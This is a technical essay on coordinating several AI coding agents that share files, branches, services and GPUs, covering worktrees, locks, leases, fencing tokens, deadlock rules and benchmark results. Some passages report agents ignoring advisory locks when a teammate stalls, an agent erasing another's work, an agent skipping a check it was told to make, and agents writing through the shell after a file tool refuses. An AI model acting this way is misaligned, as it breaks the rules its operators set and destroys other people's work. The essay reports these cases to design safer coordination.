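On PaperBench, two engineer agents in a shared workspace did slightly worse than one agent alone, although they had been told to stay apart. Geng and Neubig say the results on Commit0 differed because it supplies a skeleton of files that a manager can easily divide up, whereas with a research paper the manager has to invent the structure.

The evidence is only suggestive. PaperBench covered 20 papers, and the single agent beat CAID on 7 of them. CAID's overall advantage on PaperBench was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but Geng and Neubig did not run a significance test on worktrees versus a shared workspace, which they compared on only one model. Newer models may need the separation less, as the Sonnet 5 runs of Anthropic's game experiment suggest. CAID also cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite,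 and took longer on both.

### Does separation only postpone the conflict?

Agents that work in separate copies still have to combine their work, so separation only postpones some conflicts. When Geng and Neubig gave a library called simpy to four engineer agents, each working on different files, the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager assigned several of them different functions in the same file, and the result passed only 44.3%, even though each still had a separate worktree.

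Finding a conflict late can also waste work. Yang and colleagues point out that by the time a merge reveals a clash, the agents have already reasoned at length from incompatible assumptions. Some clashes don't show up in the merge at all. In one of their examples, agent A writes code that calls a function `f_A`, while agent B renames that function to `func_A` in another file. If the two work in separate worktrees, Git can combine their changes without reporting a conflict, because the edits are in different files, and the program then fails when A's code calls the old name. In *AI agent collisions*, the software developer Hall (2026) writes that a clean merge "only proves Git could combine the files". Hall recommends that agents declare at the start which files and interfaces they expect to change, and that someone test the combined program afterwards.

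Still, postponing a conflict until the merge is safer than letting agents save to a shared directory, because a merge keeps both versions and tests can run before either reaches the main branch. A failure at that point means repeating some work, but no agent loses its files. This works well for agents that rarely touch the same code. If they constantly change the same interface, it would take less work to settle the interface first or let one agent do all the writing.

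A and B can each have a development copy with its own port and test database, but they have to share the production service, because customers use one address and only one version can run there. The operator can run that service under an account that none of the agents can use. A can then finish its Rust version and B its Go version, but neither can install its own or stop the other's. If only one agent has a reason to change the service, the operator can follow Hall's advice for things that can't be separated, which is to allow a single writer and show everyone who it is.

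## Make agents take turns

Agents with separate working copies still have to share some things, such as the main branch, the production service and the list of open tasks. Locks and similar protocols either make agents take turns using them or check each agent's work before accepting it. The protocols differ mainly in how much time and reasoning they waste and how much they rely on agents to follow the rules.

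### How work gets lost

Yang and colleagues trace many failures of agent teams to problems that database designers have known about for decades. In a *lost update*, two agents read the same version of a file, change different parts of it and each save the whole file. The second save discards the first agent's change, and neither agent sees an error. In a *stale read*, an agent reads something, another agent changes it, and the first acts on the old version. For example, one agent writes a program that uses the network addresses in a configuration file while another agent is changing them.

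*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports a similar loss among subagents, agents that another agent launches to do part of its task. One subagent replaced two files in a shared output directory with versions that assumed a different layout for the program.

Git can also mix up two agents' work. `git add` puts a file's changes in a list called the index, and a plain `git commit` commits everything in the index, whoever added it. *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested two writers sharing one index. With a pause of 200 milliseconds, all 333 commits contained the other writer's file. The shared index also lost 4 files in 2,000 tries. Neither problem occurred when each writer had its own worktree, and therefore its own index.

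Yang and colleagues argue that agents are more exposed to these failures than databases because of a "temporal asymmetry". A tool call takes milliseconds, but the reasoning before it takes seconds or minutes. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, once every 20 minutes on average. A program that reads the file and writes it back 10 milliseconds later will miss a change about once in 120,000 tries. An agent that reasons for 10 minutes between reading and writing has a 39% chance of missing one.

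### How agents claim a task

An agent can claim a task by creating a lock file if none exists, but the check and the creation have to happen in a single step that no other process can interrupt. Otherwise, two agents that check at nearly the same moment can both find no file and both create one. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, uses `mkdir`, which creates a directory, to avoid this. If two agents run it with the same name, one creates the directory and the other gets an error and picks another task.

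The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler claimed tasks through Git instead, because each had its own container and its own copy of the code. To claim the work on "if" statements, for example, an agent wrote a file called `parse_if_statement.txt`, committed it and pushed it to the shared repository. Git refuses a push from an out-of-date copy, so an agent that tried to claim the same task a moment later had to fetch the first claim and found that it clashed with its own. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes, pushed its own and deleted the text file.

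The agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build Linux. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The claims provided only a small part of the coordination; merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them themselves.

The agents' trouble with the Linux kernel showed that different task names don't make tasks independent. UT Austin's slides give a better test, under which two tasks conflict if either writes something the other reads or writes. This test catches stale reads as well as lost updates. But applying it before the work starts requires knowing what each agent will read.

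Another team used locks without separating its agents. In September, a subagent added 25 draft posts to a file in the team's working directory, and its parent agent erased them all with `git rebase --skip`, according to *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026). On November 10, the team ran 79 subagents for about two hours in one shared checkout, under a single session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Any write that might clash with another had to wait for one of two `mkdir` locks, according to *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026).

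So a shared directory doesn't necessarily need a lock for every file. But all 79 subagents worked under one session, and probably had little reason to write out of turn. A queue for writes also doesn't prevent stale reads, since a subagent can wait its turn and then write something based on an outdated version of a file.

### When agents ignore a lock

A directory made with `mkdir` is an advisory lock, because it doesn't stop an agent from writing without it. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) studies a more elaborate advisory system, in which agents claim files through a tool that rejects a claim if another agent already holds the file. An agent can still write to a file it hasn't claimed, so Cho and Lee describe the protection as mutual exclusion "under cooperation". The agents typically broke the protocol when a teammate stalled, which is reasonable if the teammate has crashed but harmful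 if it is still thinking.

Cho and Lee also calculate how often agents would collide without claims. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the probability that at least two pick the same file is

p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and 81% with four. The real chance is probably higher, because agents with the same task tend to choose the same file.

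Claims seem to help even when agents don't always obey them. Cho and Lee had pairs of agents build the software for a financial ledger, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. Pairs with the full system averaged 0.669, pairs that shared a workspace without claims or instructions averaged 0.575, and pairs in separate workspaces averaged 0.456. For the separate workspaces, a program combined the files at the end and kept the later one when both agents had written a file with the same name. Each average comes from only 11 to 14 runs.

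The shared workspace in these tests merged simultaneous edits character by character, so no text was lost. Agents still need to take turns, because if two of them insert incompatible versions of a function, both versions remain and the program no longer compiles.

An agent can also break a rule through carelessness. *i told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026) is a first-hand account by the coordinator of several agents. The coordinator warned one agent that others might be using the same repository, then minutes later committed two files without making the check that the warning called for. The commit also included 32 other files, which two agents had marked for deletion as part of unfinished work.

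Some coding tools enforce a little more than this. Of the three that *Ring-0 by Default* examines, only Claude Code has a file-writing tool that compares versions before it overwrites a file. But such checks cover only writes made with that tool. The paper also found that when a file tool refuses a write, the agent can write to the file through the shell instead.

To enforce a lock, an operator has to close every other route to the resource. On the example server, the operator can add a deployment program that runs under the production service's separate account and installs a new version only for the agent that holds the lock. If Agent B ignores the lock, it can't install anything.

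### Who may remove a stale lock

If an agent crashes while it holds a lock, the lock remains and the other agents wait. müde describes a case in *hive-c0re*, a program that hosts agents, in which three rebuilds ran Git commands on one repository at the same time. One command failed halfway and left behind `index.lock`, the file Git uses to protect its index. Every later operation failed until someone deleted the file by hand. müde's fix makes the Git commands take turns and deletes any leftover lock when the host program starts.

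Startup is a fairly safe time to do this, because the program's own Git commands haven't begun. While agents are running, it is much harder to tell whether a lock is stale. If A's lock is 20 minutes old, A may have crashed or still be reasoning about a hard problem.

A plain directory lock works only if B chooses not to delete A's lock, because any process that can create locks in a folder can normally delete the other locks there too. Deleting A's lock can do damage even when B is right that A has crashed. Suppose B and C both notice the crash. B deletes A's lock and creates its own. C, acting on what it saw a moment earlier, then deletes B's new lock and creates another. B and C now both believe that they hold the lock.

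The Git tool git-stk uses better evidence than a lock's age to decide whether it has been abandoned. Each lock records its holder's process ID, and git-stk takes over a lock only if that process no longer exists. This can still fail if the agents run in separate PID namespaces, because one agent can't see the other's process and a running holder appears to have exited.

A safer rule is that no agent may remove another's lock. If the agents have separate user accounts, Linux can enforce this with the "sticky bit", a setting on a folder that lets only a file's owner, the folder's owner or root delete the file. The supervisor can own the folder. It tracks which agents have exited, so it can delete the locks they leave behind. B can report that a lock looks stale, but the supervisor decides whether to remove it.

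### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. The coordination tool dibs uses leases for coding agents, so a crashed agent's claims expire without anyone having to remove them.

But a lease can also run out while its holder is still working. Kleppmann (2016) explains how this corrupts data. A program takes a lease on a file, reads the file and then pauses, perhaps because its language runtime is freeing memory. The lease expires, and a second program takes over and updates the file. The first program then resumes as if no time had passed and writes its old version over the new one. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The write can also be delayed in the network. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

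Kleppmann worried about pauses that were rare accidents, but an agent's lease can expire while the agent is simply thinking. A harness could keep renewing the lease for as long as the agent runs, but then an agent stuck in a loop would also keep its lease.

Kleppmann's solution is the *fencing token*, a number that goes up each time someone takes the lease. Suppose A gets the lease for the production service with token 33 and reasons for so long that the lease expires. B gets token 34 and installs its version. When A then tries to install its own version with token 33, the deployment program refuses because it has already accepted 34.

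This works even if the lock service mistakenly treated A as crashed. Kleppmann calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong", and with fencing a bad guess makes A lose some work but doesn't damage the service.

Kleppmann recommends checking tokens on every access to the resource, including reads. Suppose B has read the current version under token 34 but hasn't written to it. If the resource checks only writes, the highest token it has recorded is 33, so it accepts A's late write. B then overwrites A's change without having seen it. If B's read also carried its token, the resource would have recorded 34 and would reject A's write.

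Fencing works only if the resource can compare numbers and refuse requests. An ordinary file can't, so the operator has to put a program in front of it, as with the production service. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, which prevent duplicated work, from locks for correctness, which prevent damage. Carlini's task claims were mostly for efficiency, since two agents on one task waste money but can still merge their changes, so a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough. A lock on a production database needs fencing or something equally strict.

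### Lock first or check afterwards

A task usually involves several resources, and a separate lock on each doesn't guarantee that the result makes sense as a whole. Databases aim for *serializability*, which means that running tasks at the same time must produce the same result as running them one after another in some order.

Two classical methods achieve this. In *two-phase locking*, a task takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds them all until it finishes. Several tasks can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock shuts out all other tasks. In *optimistic control*, tasks take no locks. Each keeps its changes in a private copy, and at the end the system checks whether another task has changed what this one read. If not, the system installs the changes. Otherwise it discards them and the task starts again.

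Suppose three agents each reason for 10 minutes and then write for 10 seconds. If each has to lock everything for its whole task, they run one after another and take 30 minutes 30 seconds in total.

With optimistic control, all three agents reason at once. If no write invalidates another agent's work, the agents write one after another and all finish within 10 min 30 s. If every write invalidates all unfinished work, the first agent finishes after 10 min 10 s and the other two start again. The second finishes after 20 min 20 s, and the third then starts for the third time and finishes after 30 min 30 s.

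| Method | Total time | Rounds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the whole task | 30 min 30 s | 3 |
| Optimistic, no conflicts | 10 min 30 s | 3 |
| Optimistic, every write conflicts | 30 min 30 s | 6 |

In the worst case, optimistic control takes as long as locking and uses twice as much reasoning. The waste grows with the number of agents. Ten agents would need 55 rounds of reasoning instead of 10.

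Yang and colleagues say that neither locks nor retries suit agents in general, because agents reason for so long. A lock keeps other agents waiting during that time, and each retry repeats minutes of paid computation. The better choice depends on how often the agents conflict. Faster models would help with both methods by shortening the time in which a conflict can arise.

Locking only the 10 seconds of writing would also take 10 min 30 s in total, but it wouldn't catch stale reads. This is safe only if the agent checks, while it holds the lock, that nothing it relied on has changed. The agent can release the lock for jobs that don't touch the shared resource. müde's host program releases its lock before the slow part of a rebuild, so the slow parts of different rebuilds can run at the same time.

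Optimistic control is also harder with agents because the system has to know what each agent has read. A database processes every query, so it can track reads, but an agent might have searched a whole repository through the shell or remember a file it read an hour ago. *S-Bus* (2026), a layer that applies optimistic control to text that agents share, infers what they read from their web requests and guarantees correctness only for the reads it can observe. On one set of programming tasks, it could not observe 74% of the reads.

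When a check fails, the error message also affects what an agent can do next. Yang and colleagues contrast a bare "please retry" with a message that names the file, the function and the other agent involved. With the fuller message, an agent can work on something else or ask the other agent to wait. Without an explanation, agents may come up with their own, as did the ones that blamed a guardrail for their dead processes.

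### Let the agent judge whether its plan survives

Locks and retries both treat every overlap as a real conflict. If one agent has read a notes file and another adds a line to the end of it, optimistic control makes the first agent start again, although the new line probably doesn't affect its plan. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that instead reports the change to the agent, which decides whether its plan still works and repairs only the parts that don't.

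One of their tests involves two agents on a cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. A repair agent has to find every service that runs a faulty software image and restore the right one. A release agent has to create a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services, with the same image as the original. The release agent reads the image before the repair, so it copies the faulty one. The repair agent lists the faulty services before the canary appears, so it doesn't repair the canary. Both agents report success, but the canary has a faulty image and is ready to receive customer traffic.

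Neither agent made a mistake given what it had read. They never wrote to the same service, so letting each agent write only to its own services wouldn't have helped.

With CoAgent, the release agent got a message as soon as the repair agent changed the image. It reread the image, concluded that only one canary setting was wrong, and corrected it 6.4 seconds after the change. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after another, 53.1 with two-phase locking and 63.7 with optimistic control.

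Messages alone would not be enough. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. Each write makes the other agent's answer wrong, so they would correct each other forever. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents at the start. Only the lower-ranked agent has to adjust to the other's changes, and the final result must be the same as if the agents had run one at a time in order of rank.

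Writes take effect immediately, because nobody can make a private copy of a live cluster. Each tool therefore saves what it needs to reverse its own action. If a higher-ranked agent writes late, the system can undo the lower-ranked agent's write, apply the late one and then restore the order. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reversed, so an agent has to wait to take them until every agent ranked above it has finished.

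Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten workloads, five from WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, and five from AIOpsLab, a set of repair tasks on a live cluster. The tasks were designed for single agents, so the researchers added a second agent to each, with a task chosen to clash with the first agent's. They ran every combination of workload and method ten times on an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and counted a run as correct if its result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

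| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Errors and costs |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | only 13% of runs correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run, 1.83× the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | correctness within 5% of taking turns, 1.15× the tokens |

CoAgent was nearly as fast as no coordination at all and almost as reliable as running one agent at a time. Two-phase locking gained hardly anything, mainly because the agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other in a circle when they tried to write.

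This is the strongest technical case for leaving part of the decision to the agents. A lock service can't determine whether a changed image matters to a canary, but an agent that understands its task can. However, the results come from pairs that the researchers built to clash, and the classical methods perform worst under those conditions. On tasks that seldom overlap, optimistic control would rarely have to restart an agent. The tests also involved only two agents at a time, whereas a busy server might have dozens sending each other notices.

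### What CoAgent assumes about the agents

Lyu and colleagues state three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task when it runs alone. It must act on shared resources only through registered tools, which declare what they read and write. When it gets a notice, it must correctly judge whether its plan is affected and repair exactly the affected steps.

The system enforces much of the second assumption. It doesn't give working agents a general shell, and it delivers notices before an agent's next step. A separate, privileged agent builds new tools on request and declares what they touch. An operator has to trust that agent, because if it leaves something out of a declaration, the affected agents never get a notice.

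Nothing enforces the third assumption. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent received the notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes, which seems likely, but a better model won't necessarily be more willing to act on a notice. A notice usually means extra work and sometimes means the agent's result is no longer any good, so an agent under pressure to finish could decide that the change doesn't affect it. Cho and Lee's agents departed from their protocol when a teammate held them up. No agent in the CoAgent experiments stood to gain by ignoring a notice.

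The first assumption also rules out conflicting instructions, because it requires that the tasks be able to succeed in any order. If A is rewriting the production service in Rust and B is rewriting it in Go, CoAgent could rank A first and B second, and the service would end up in Go. That result is correct by the protocol's standard, even though A's user asked for Rust.

An operator can rely less on the agents' judgement by testing the result. A short script can check that a canary runs the same image as its service, whatever the release agent decided about the notice. Similarly, when A asks to install a new version, the deployment program on the example server can compare the version A started from with the one now running, and refuse if they differ. If the difference is harmless, A only has to run its tests against the current version and ask again.

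## Prevent and break deadlocks

Locks keep two agents from changing the same thing at once, but they can also leave both agents stuck. Suppose agent A has locked the production service and now wants the main branch, to merge the version it is about to install. Agent B has locked the main branch and wants the production service, to try out its change before merging. Neither will release its lock until it has finished, so each waits for the other. This is a deadlock, a circle of agents in which each waits for something the next one holds. Both tasks would have succeeded if the agents had run them one after the other.

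Agents hold many locks for minutes at a time, so they deadlock more easily than database transactions do. Lyu and colleagues call such deadlocks "routine rather than exceptional".

### Four conditions

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that a deadlock requires:

- *Mutual exclusion*: only one task at a time can use the resource.
- *Hold and wait*: tasks keep what they have while they wait for more.
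- *No preemption*: nobody can take a resource from a task that is still using it.
- *Circular wait*: each task in a circle holds something that the next one wants.

A deadlock requires all four conditions at once, so a builder only has to remove one. Mutual exclusion is the hardest to remove completely, because two tasks can safely share a file only if neither is changing it. Giving each task its own working copy removes mutual exclusion for the files in that copy, but the tasks still share one production service.

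To remove hold and wait, each agent can request everything it needs at the start and begin only once it has all of it. A shared program has to grant the whole set in one step, so the agents can't easily do this alone. Requesting everything at the start also wastes capacity, because if A needs 6 GPUs only for the last hour of its job, it has to hold all 6 from the beginning. An agent also often doesn't know at the start what it will need to change, because its plan emerges as it works, as Lyu and colleagues point out.

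An agent can also release everything it holds whenever it is refused another lock, and try again later. This removes the no-preemption condition without requiring any authority. But Coffman and colleagues consider this approach convenient only for resources whose state is easy to save and restore, such as a processor. An agent that releases the main branch halfway through a merge may have to start the merge again.

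### A fixed order

The circle can't form if all agents take locks in the same order. Suppose the production service is number 1 and the main branch is number 2, and an agent may request only locks with higher numbers than those it already holds. B then has to lock the service before the main branch. If A already has the service, B waits without holding anything A needs.

This works for any number of agents. If agents were waiting for each other in a circle, each would be waiting for a lock with a higher number than the one it holds. The numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

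The drawback, according to course notes from WPI, is that the required order may not match the order in which a process needs the resources. This is worse for agents, because they discover which resources they need as they work. If B finds out halfway through a merge that it needs the service, it has to release the main branch, take both locks in the right order and check whether the branch has changed in the meantime.

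Two agents can deadlock even over a single file. If both hold a shared lock for reading and then ask for an exclusive lock for writing, each waits for the other to release its read lock. Many of the deadlocks in Lyu and colleagues' tests involved an agent that tried to turn a read lock into a write lock. To prevent them, the rule also has to forbid such upgrades, so an agent that might write must take the exclusive lock from the start. Other agents then can't read the file while that agent decides whether to write.

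Once somebody has numbered the locks, agents can follow a fixed order by themselves, but a single agent that breaks the order can be enough to cause a deadlock. IBM's operating system OS/360 had a similar weakness. Coffman and colleagues report that it acquired storage, devices and data for each job step in a fixed order, but programs could also make their own lock requests and deadlock that way. A lock service can prevent this by refusing any request that is out of order, and it only needs a record of which locks each agent already holds.

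### The banker's algorithm

A fixed order is less useful for GPUs, which are interchangeable and which agents request in varying numbers. The banker's algorithm deals with this case by looking ahead. Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, treats the resource as money that a banker lends. Each process states its *need* in advance, meaning the most it will ever hold at once. Its *loan* is what it holds now, and its *claim* is what it could still ask for:

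claim = need − loan

Suppose A, B and C draw on the example server's 8 GPUs without any reserved shares.

| Agent | Loan | Need | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They hold 6 GPUs, so 2 are free. Under the banker's algorithm, a situation is safe if the agents can finish in some order even if each first asks for its full need. Each agent's claim must be no larger than the number of GPUs free now plus those returned by the agents before it in that order.

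If A asks for one more GPU, the banker works out the result of granting it. A would hold 4 GPUs and could still claim 2 more, and 1 would be free.

1. C's claim is 1, so C can finish. It returns everything it holds, which leaves 2 free.
2. B's claim is 2, so B can finish, which leaves 4 free.
3. A's claim is 2, so A can finish, and all 8 are free.

The request is safe, and the banker grants it.

If A asks for 2 GPUs instead, granting the request would leave A holding 5 with a claim of 1, and no GPUs would be free. A and C could each still ask for 1, and B for 2, and the banker couldn't guarantee any of those requests. It therefore makes A wait, even though 2 GPUs are idle. Once C finishes, 3 GPUs are free, so the banker can give A 2 and keep 1 back, which is all that A could still need.

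An unsafe situation may never become a deadlock. C might finish without ever asking for its second GPU, in which case A could have had its two GPUs straight away. The banker sometimes delays harmless requests like this because it grants only those that are safe in the worst case.

The test takes little computation because, as Dijkstra proved, the banker never has to go back and try a different order. An agent that finishes only adds to the free GPUs, so letting it go first never makes things harder for the rest. If the banker reaches a point where none of the remaining agents can finish, no other order would have worked.

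Agents can't run this algorithm among themselves unless they trust one another completely. Whoever decides has to know how many GPUs each agent has borrowed and how many it needs, and no agent may take a GPU without asking. On a shared server, a scheduler makes these decisions.

It also depends on whether an agent can state its maximum need in advance. For GPUs, it often can, because a training script usually specifies how many it will use. The scheduler can refuse any request above the stated maximum, so an agent that understates its need mostly hurts itself. Overstating can hurt the other agents too. If A, B and C all declared a need of 8 as a precaution, the banker could lend nothing to B or C once A held a single GPU, and the three would run one at a time.

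An agent usually can't say in advance which files and services it will need. An agent looking for a bug doesn't know which files it will have to change until it finds the bug, and if it declared the whole repository, it would lock everyone else out.

Conventional software has the same difficulty. According to a University of Virginia course reading, no modern software is known to use the banker's algorithm, partly because programs can't always work out a small enough maximum in advance. Dijkstra's own note disclaims any renewed interest in using the algorithm for scheduling. Coffman and colleagues describe a simpler version that checks needs only when a task starts and never runs two tasks together if they could deadlock. On the example server, A and B would take turns and C could run alongside either. This leaves more GPUs idle, but the scheduler makes only one decision per job.

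### Find a deadlock after it forms

A system can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. It keeps a *wait-for graph*, which has a point for each agent and an arrow from every waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. If there is only one of each resource, a deadlock exists exactly when some of the arrows form a circle.

When resources are interchangeable, a circle of waiting agents doesn't always mean deadlock. Suppose the scheduler had granted A's request for two GPUs, so that A holds 5, B holds 2 and C holds 1. A then asks for one more and B for two. A and B are now waiting for each other, but C is still working. If C finishes without asking for more, A gets its GPU, finishes and returns enough for B. If C asks for a second GPU first, all three are stuck. Coffman and colleagues therefore give a different test for this case. It works like the banker's, except that it uses each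 agent's current requests instead of its possible future ones, so it suits agents better because it requires no forecasts.

Detecting a deadlock requires a common authority that can see all the agents' waits, because each agent sees only its own. If an agent checks every minute whether a colleague has answered its message, a lock service has no record of the wait and can't include it in the graph. *SyncPlan* (2026) avoids this problem by making waiting an explicit step in each agent's plan, such as waiting for a teammate to arrive. The system continually checks for circular waits, and when it finds one, a coordinator makes a new plan. This breaks the deadlock without choosing a loser, but it works only if the coordinator controls all the agents' actions.

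To break a deadlock, a lock service usually has to pick a victim, an agent that must release its locks and start again. Coffman and colleagues suggest assigning each resource a penalty for removal and choosing the set with the lowest total penalty. The penalties depend on how long a task has been running.

Agents lose a lot of time and work when they have to start again. In Lyu and colleagues' test with the repair agent and the release agent, two-phase locking produced a deadlock after about 16 seconds. The detector chose the release agent to restart, and that agent dropped its locks. Its first read after restarting was blocked by a lock that the repair agent would hold until the end of its task. The release agent had to wait again and then redo all its work. It spent about 21 seconds suspended in total.

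The victim may also have made changes before it was aborted. Unless its tools can undo their actions, as Lyu and colleagues' tools could, its half-finished work remains for the next agent to find.

### Timeouts

An agent can also give up after waiting for a set time and release what it holds. This requires no graph or authority, but the agent can't tell whether it is deadlocked or waiting for another agent that is still working. A one-minute timeout will often throw away good work, but with a one-hour timeout, every real deadlock lasts an hour.

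A lease also removes one of the conditions for deadlock, no preemption, because the lock expires. *Programming Concurrent Systems* (2023) calls leases a workaround and says that distributed systems tend to avoid locks and rely on methods such as sharding, which splits the data into parts. Giving each agent its own files follows the same idea. Timeouts work best as a backup for waits that a lock service can't detect.

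### Let the older task win

*System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 2009, a reprint of work from 1978) introduces two rules that prevent deadlocks without a graph, a forecast or a fixed order. Each task gets a timestamp when it starts. When a task requests a lock that another task holds, the system compares their timestamps.

| Situation | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
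|---|---|---|
| The older task asks for the younger one's lock | The older task waits | The younger task aborts |
| The younger task asks for the older one's lock | The younger task aborts | The younger task waits |

Suppose agent A started at 9:00 and holds the lock on the production service, while agent B started at 9:05 and holds the lock on the main branch. Under wait-die, A may wait for the branch because A started first. When B asks for the service, B has to abort, which means releasing all its locks and starting again, and A gets the branch. Under wound-wait, B has to abort as soon as A asks for the branch.

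Neither rule allows a circle of waiting tasks to form. With wait-die, tasks wait only for younger tasks, so each task in a circle would have to be older than the next, and therefore older than itself. With wound-wait, tasks wait only for older ones, and the same argument applies in reverse.

The University of Washington's *Two TS Schemes* explains that in both schemes, an aborted task restarts with its original timestamp. A and other tasks that started before 9:05 may make B abort. But those tasks eventually finish, and every new task is younger, so B becomes the oldest and no other task can make it abort. If B got a new timestamp after each attempt, it would be the youngest every time and might never finish.

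Linux uses both rules for the memory buffers that graphics chips work on. The Linux kernel documentation's *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design* explains that the kernel could not lock buffers in a fixed order because each application determines the order in which its buffers appear. Agents create the same difficulty when they decide what to lock as they go.

According to the documentation, wound-wait usually makes tasks abort less often, but each recovery takes more work. In the kernel's version, a younger task that has lost a conflict keeps running until it next asks for a lock that is in use. If it never needs one, it finishes normally. This would suit agents, since a lock service could tell an agent that it has lost when the agent asks for such a lock. A task that aborts waits for the contested lock before it tries again, because restarting without waiting would probably fail in the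 same way.

These rules fall between leaving conflicts to the agents and giving them all to a central arbiter. Each decision is local because it only compares the numbers of two tasks. But the agents have to obey the result, and they can't report their own starting times, since any of them could then claim to be the oldest. Linux issues numbered tickets from a global counter, and a lock service could do the same for agents. The service should issue one ticket per task and cancel it when the task ends. Otherwise, an agent could keep an old ticket and win every later dispute.

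A task's age is easy to check, but it doesn't indicate how important the task is. A trivial task that began at 9:00 can force an urgent repair that began at 9:05 to start over. An operator who wants to avoid this also needs priorities, and then has to make sure that low-priority tasks still finish eventually.

### What language models do at Dijkstra's table

Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is the best-known illustration of deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, every fork is in use and nobody can eat.

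Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the philosophers' seats to language models. At each step, a model can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. It sees the state of its own two forks, and its instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximise the whole group's meals and share them fairly. In one mode all the philosophers act at once, and in the other they act one at a time. Every seat has the same model, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. With five philosophers and no messages, the deadlock rates over 20 or 30 episodes were:

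| Model | All act at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the philosophers acted at once, a program that chose its actions at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although its lead over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to reason alike and reach for the fork on the same side, which is less likely when choices are random. When the philosophers acted one at a time, each could see what the previous one had done, and most models avoided deadlock entirely. Claude and Grok still deadlocked sometimes, mainly because they waited too much, and DPBench also counts an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough.

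The deadlock rates probably exaggerate how stuck the models were. DPBench records a deadlock the first time all the forks are taken and no philosopher has two, even though any philosopher could release a fork at the next step. The rates therefore don't measure whether the models could have recovered.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then took the worst performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed one thing at a time:

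| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before acting | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a grabbing order based on seat number | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

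One round of messages hardly helped, presumably because the models all announce their plans at the same time and can't respond to each other's plans before acting. Three rounds gave them time to settle who would go first, but required four to five times as many model calls. Even then, they did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Letting the model remember earlier steps made no clear difference.

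Under the most productive prompt, even-numbered philosophers were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and whoever misses it waits without holding one, so the philosophers can't all be holding one fork while waiting for another. The rule takes one paragraph to state and requires no messages, but meals were distributed less equally than in any other version that avoided deadlock.

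The larger table helped because a deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork at the same time, which is less likely with ten philosophers. This offers little protection on a server, where two agents and two locks are enough for a deadlock.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. The evidence is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tested the prompts and the longer discussions only on that model, and deadlock rates under identical rules still ranged from 25% to 90%. All the philosophers also shared a goal. An agent whose user is waiting for a result has more reason to grab a fork out of turn, and a rule in a prompt doesn't stop it from doing so.

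Newer models do better in some cases. In a follow-up study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five philosophers acted one after another in a shuffled order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The setup differs too much from DPBench to show how far each company's models have improved.

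The follow-up also shows that a low deadlock rate can mislead, because a philosopher who does nothing useful never causes a deadlock. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes but never ate. It still scored 0.83 on average, close to the best model's 0.87, because the scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. After Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on this score, it deadlocked about as often as before (90% against 87%) and ate less. Tests of a lock service should count finished tasks as well as deadlocks.

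### Livelock

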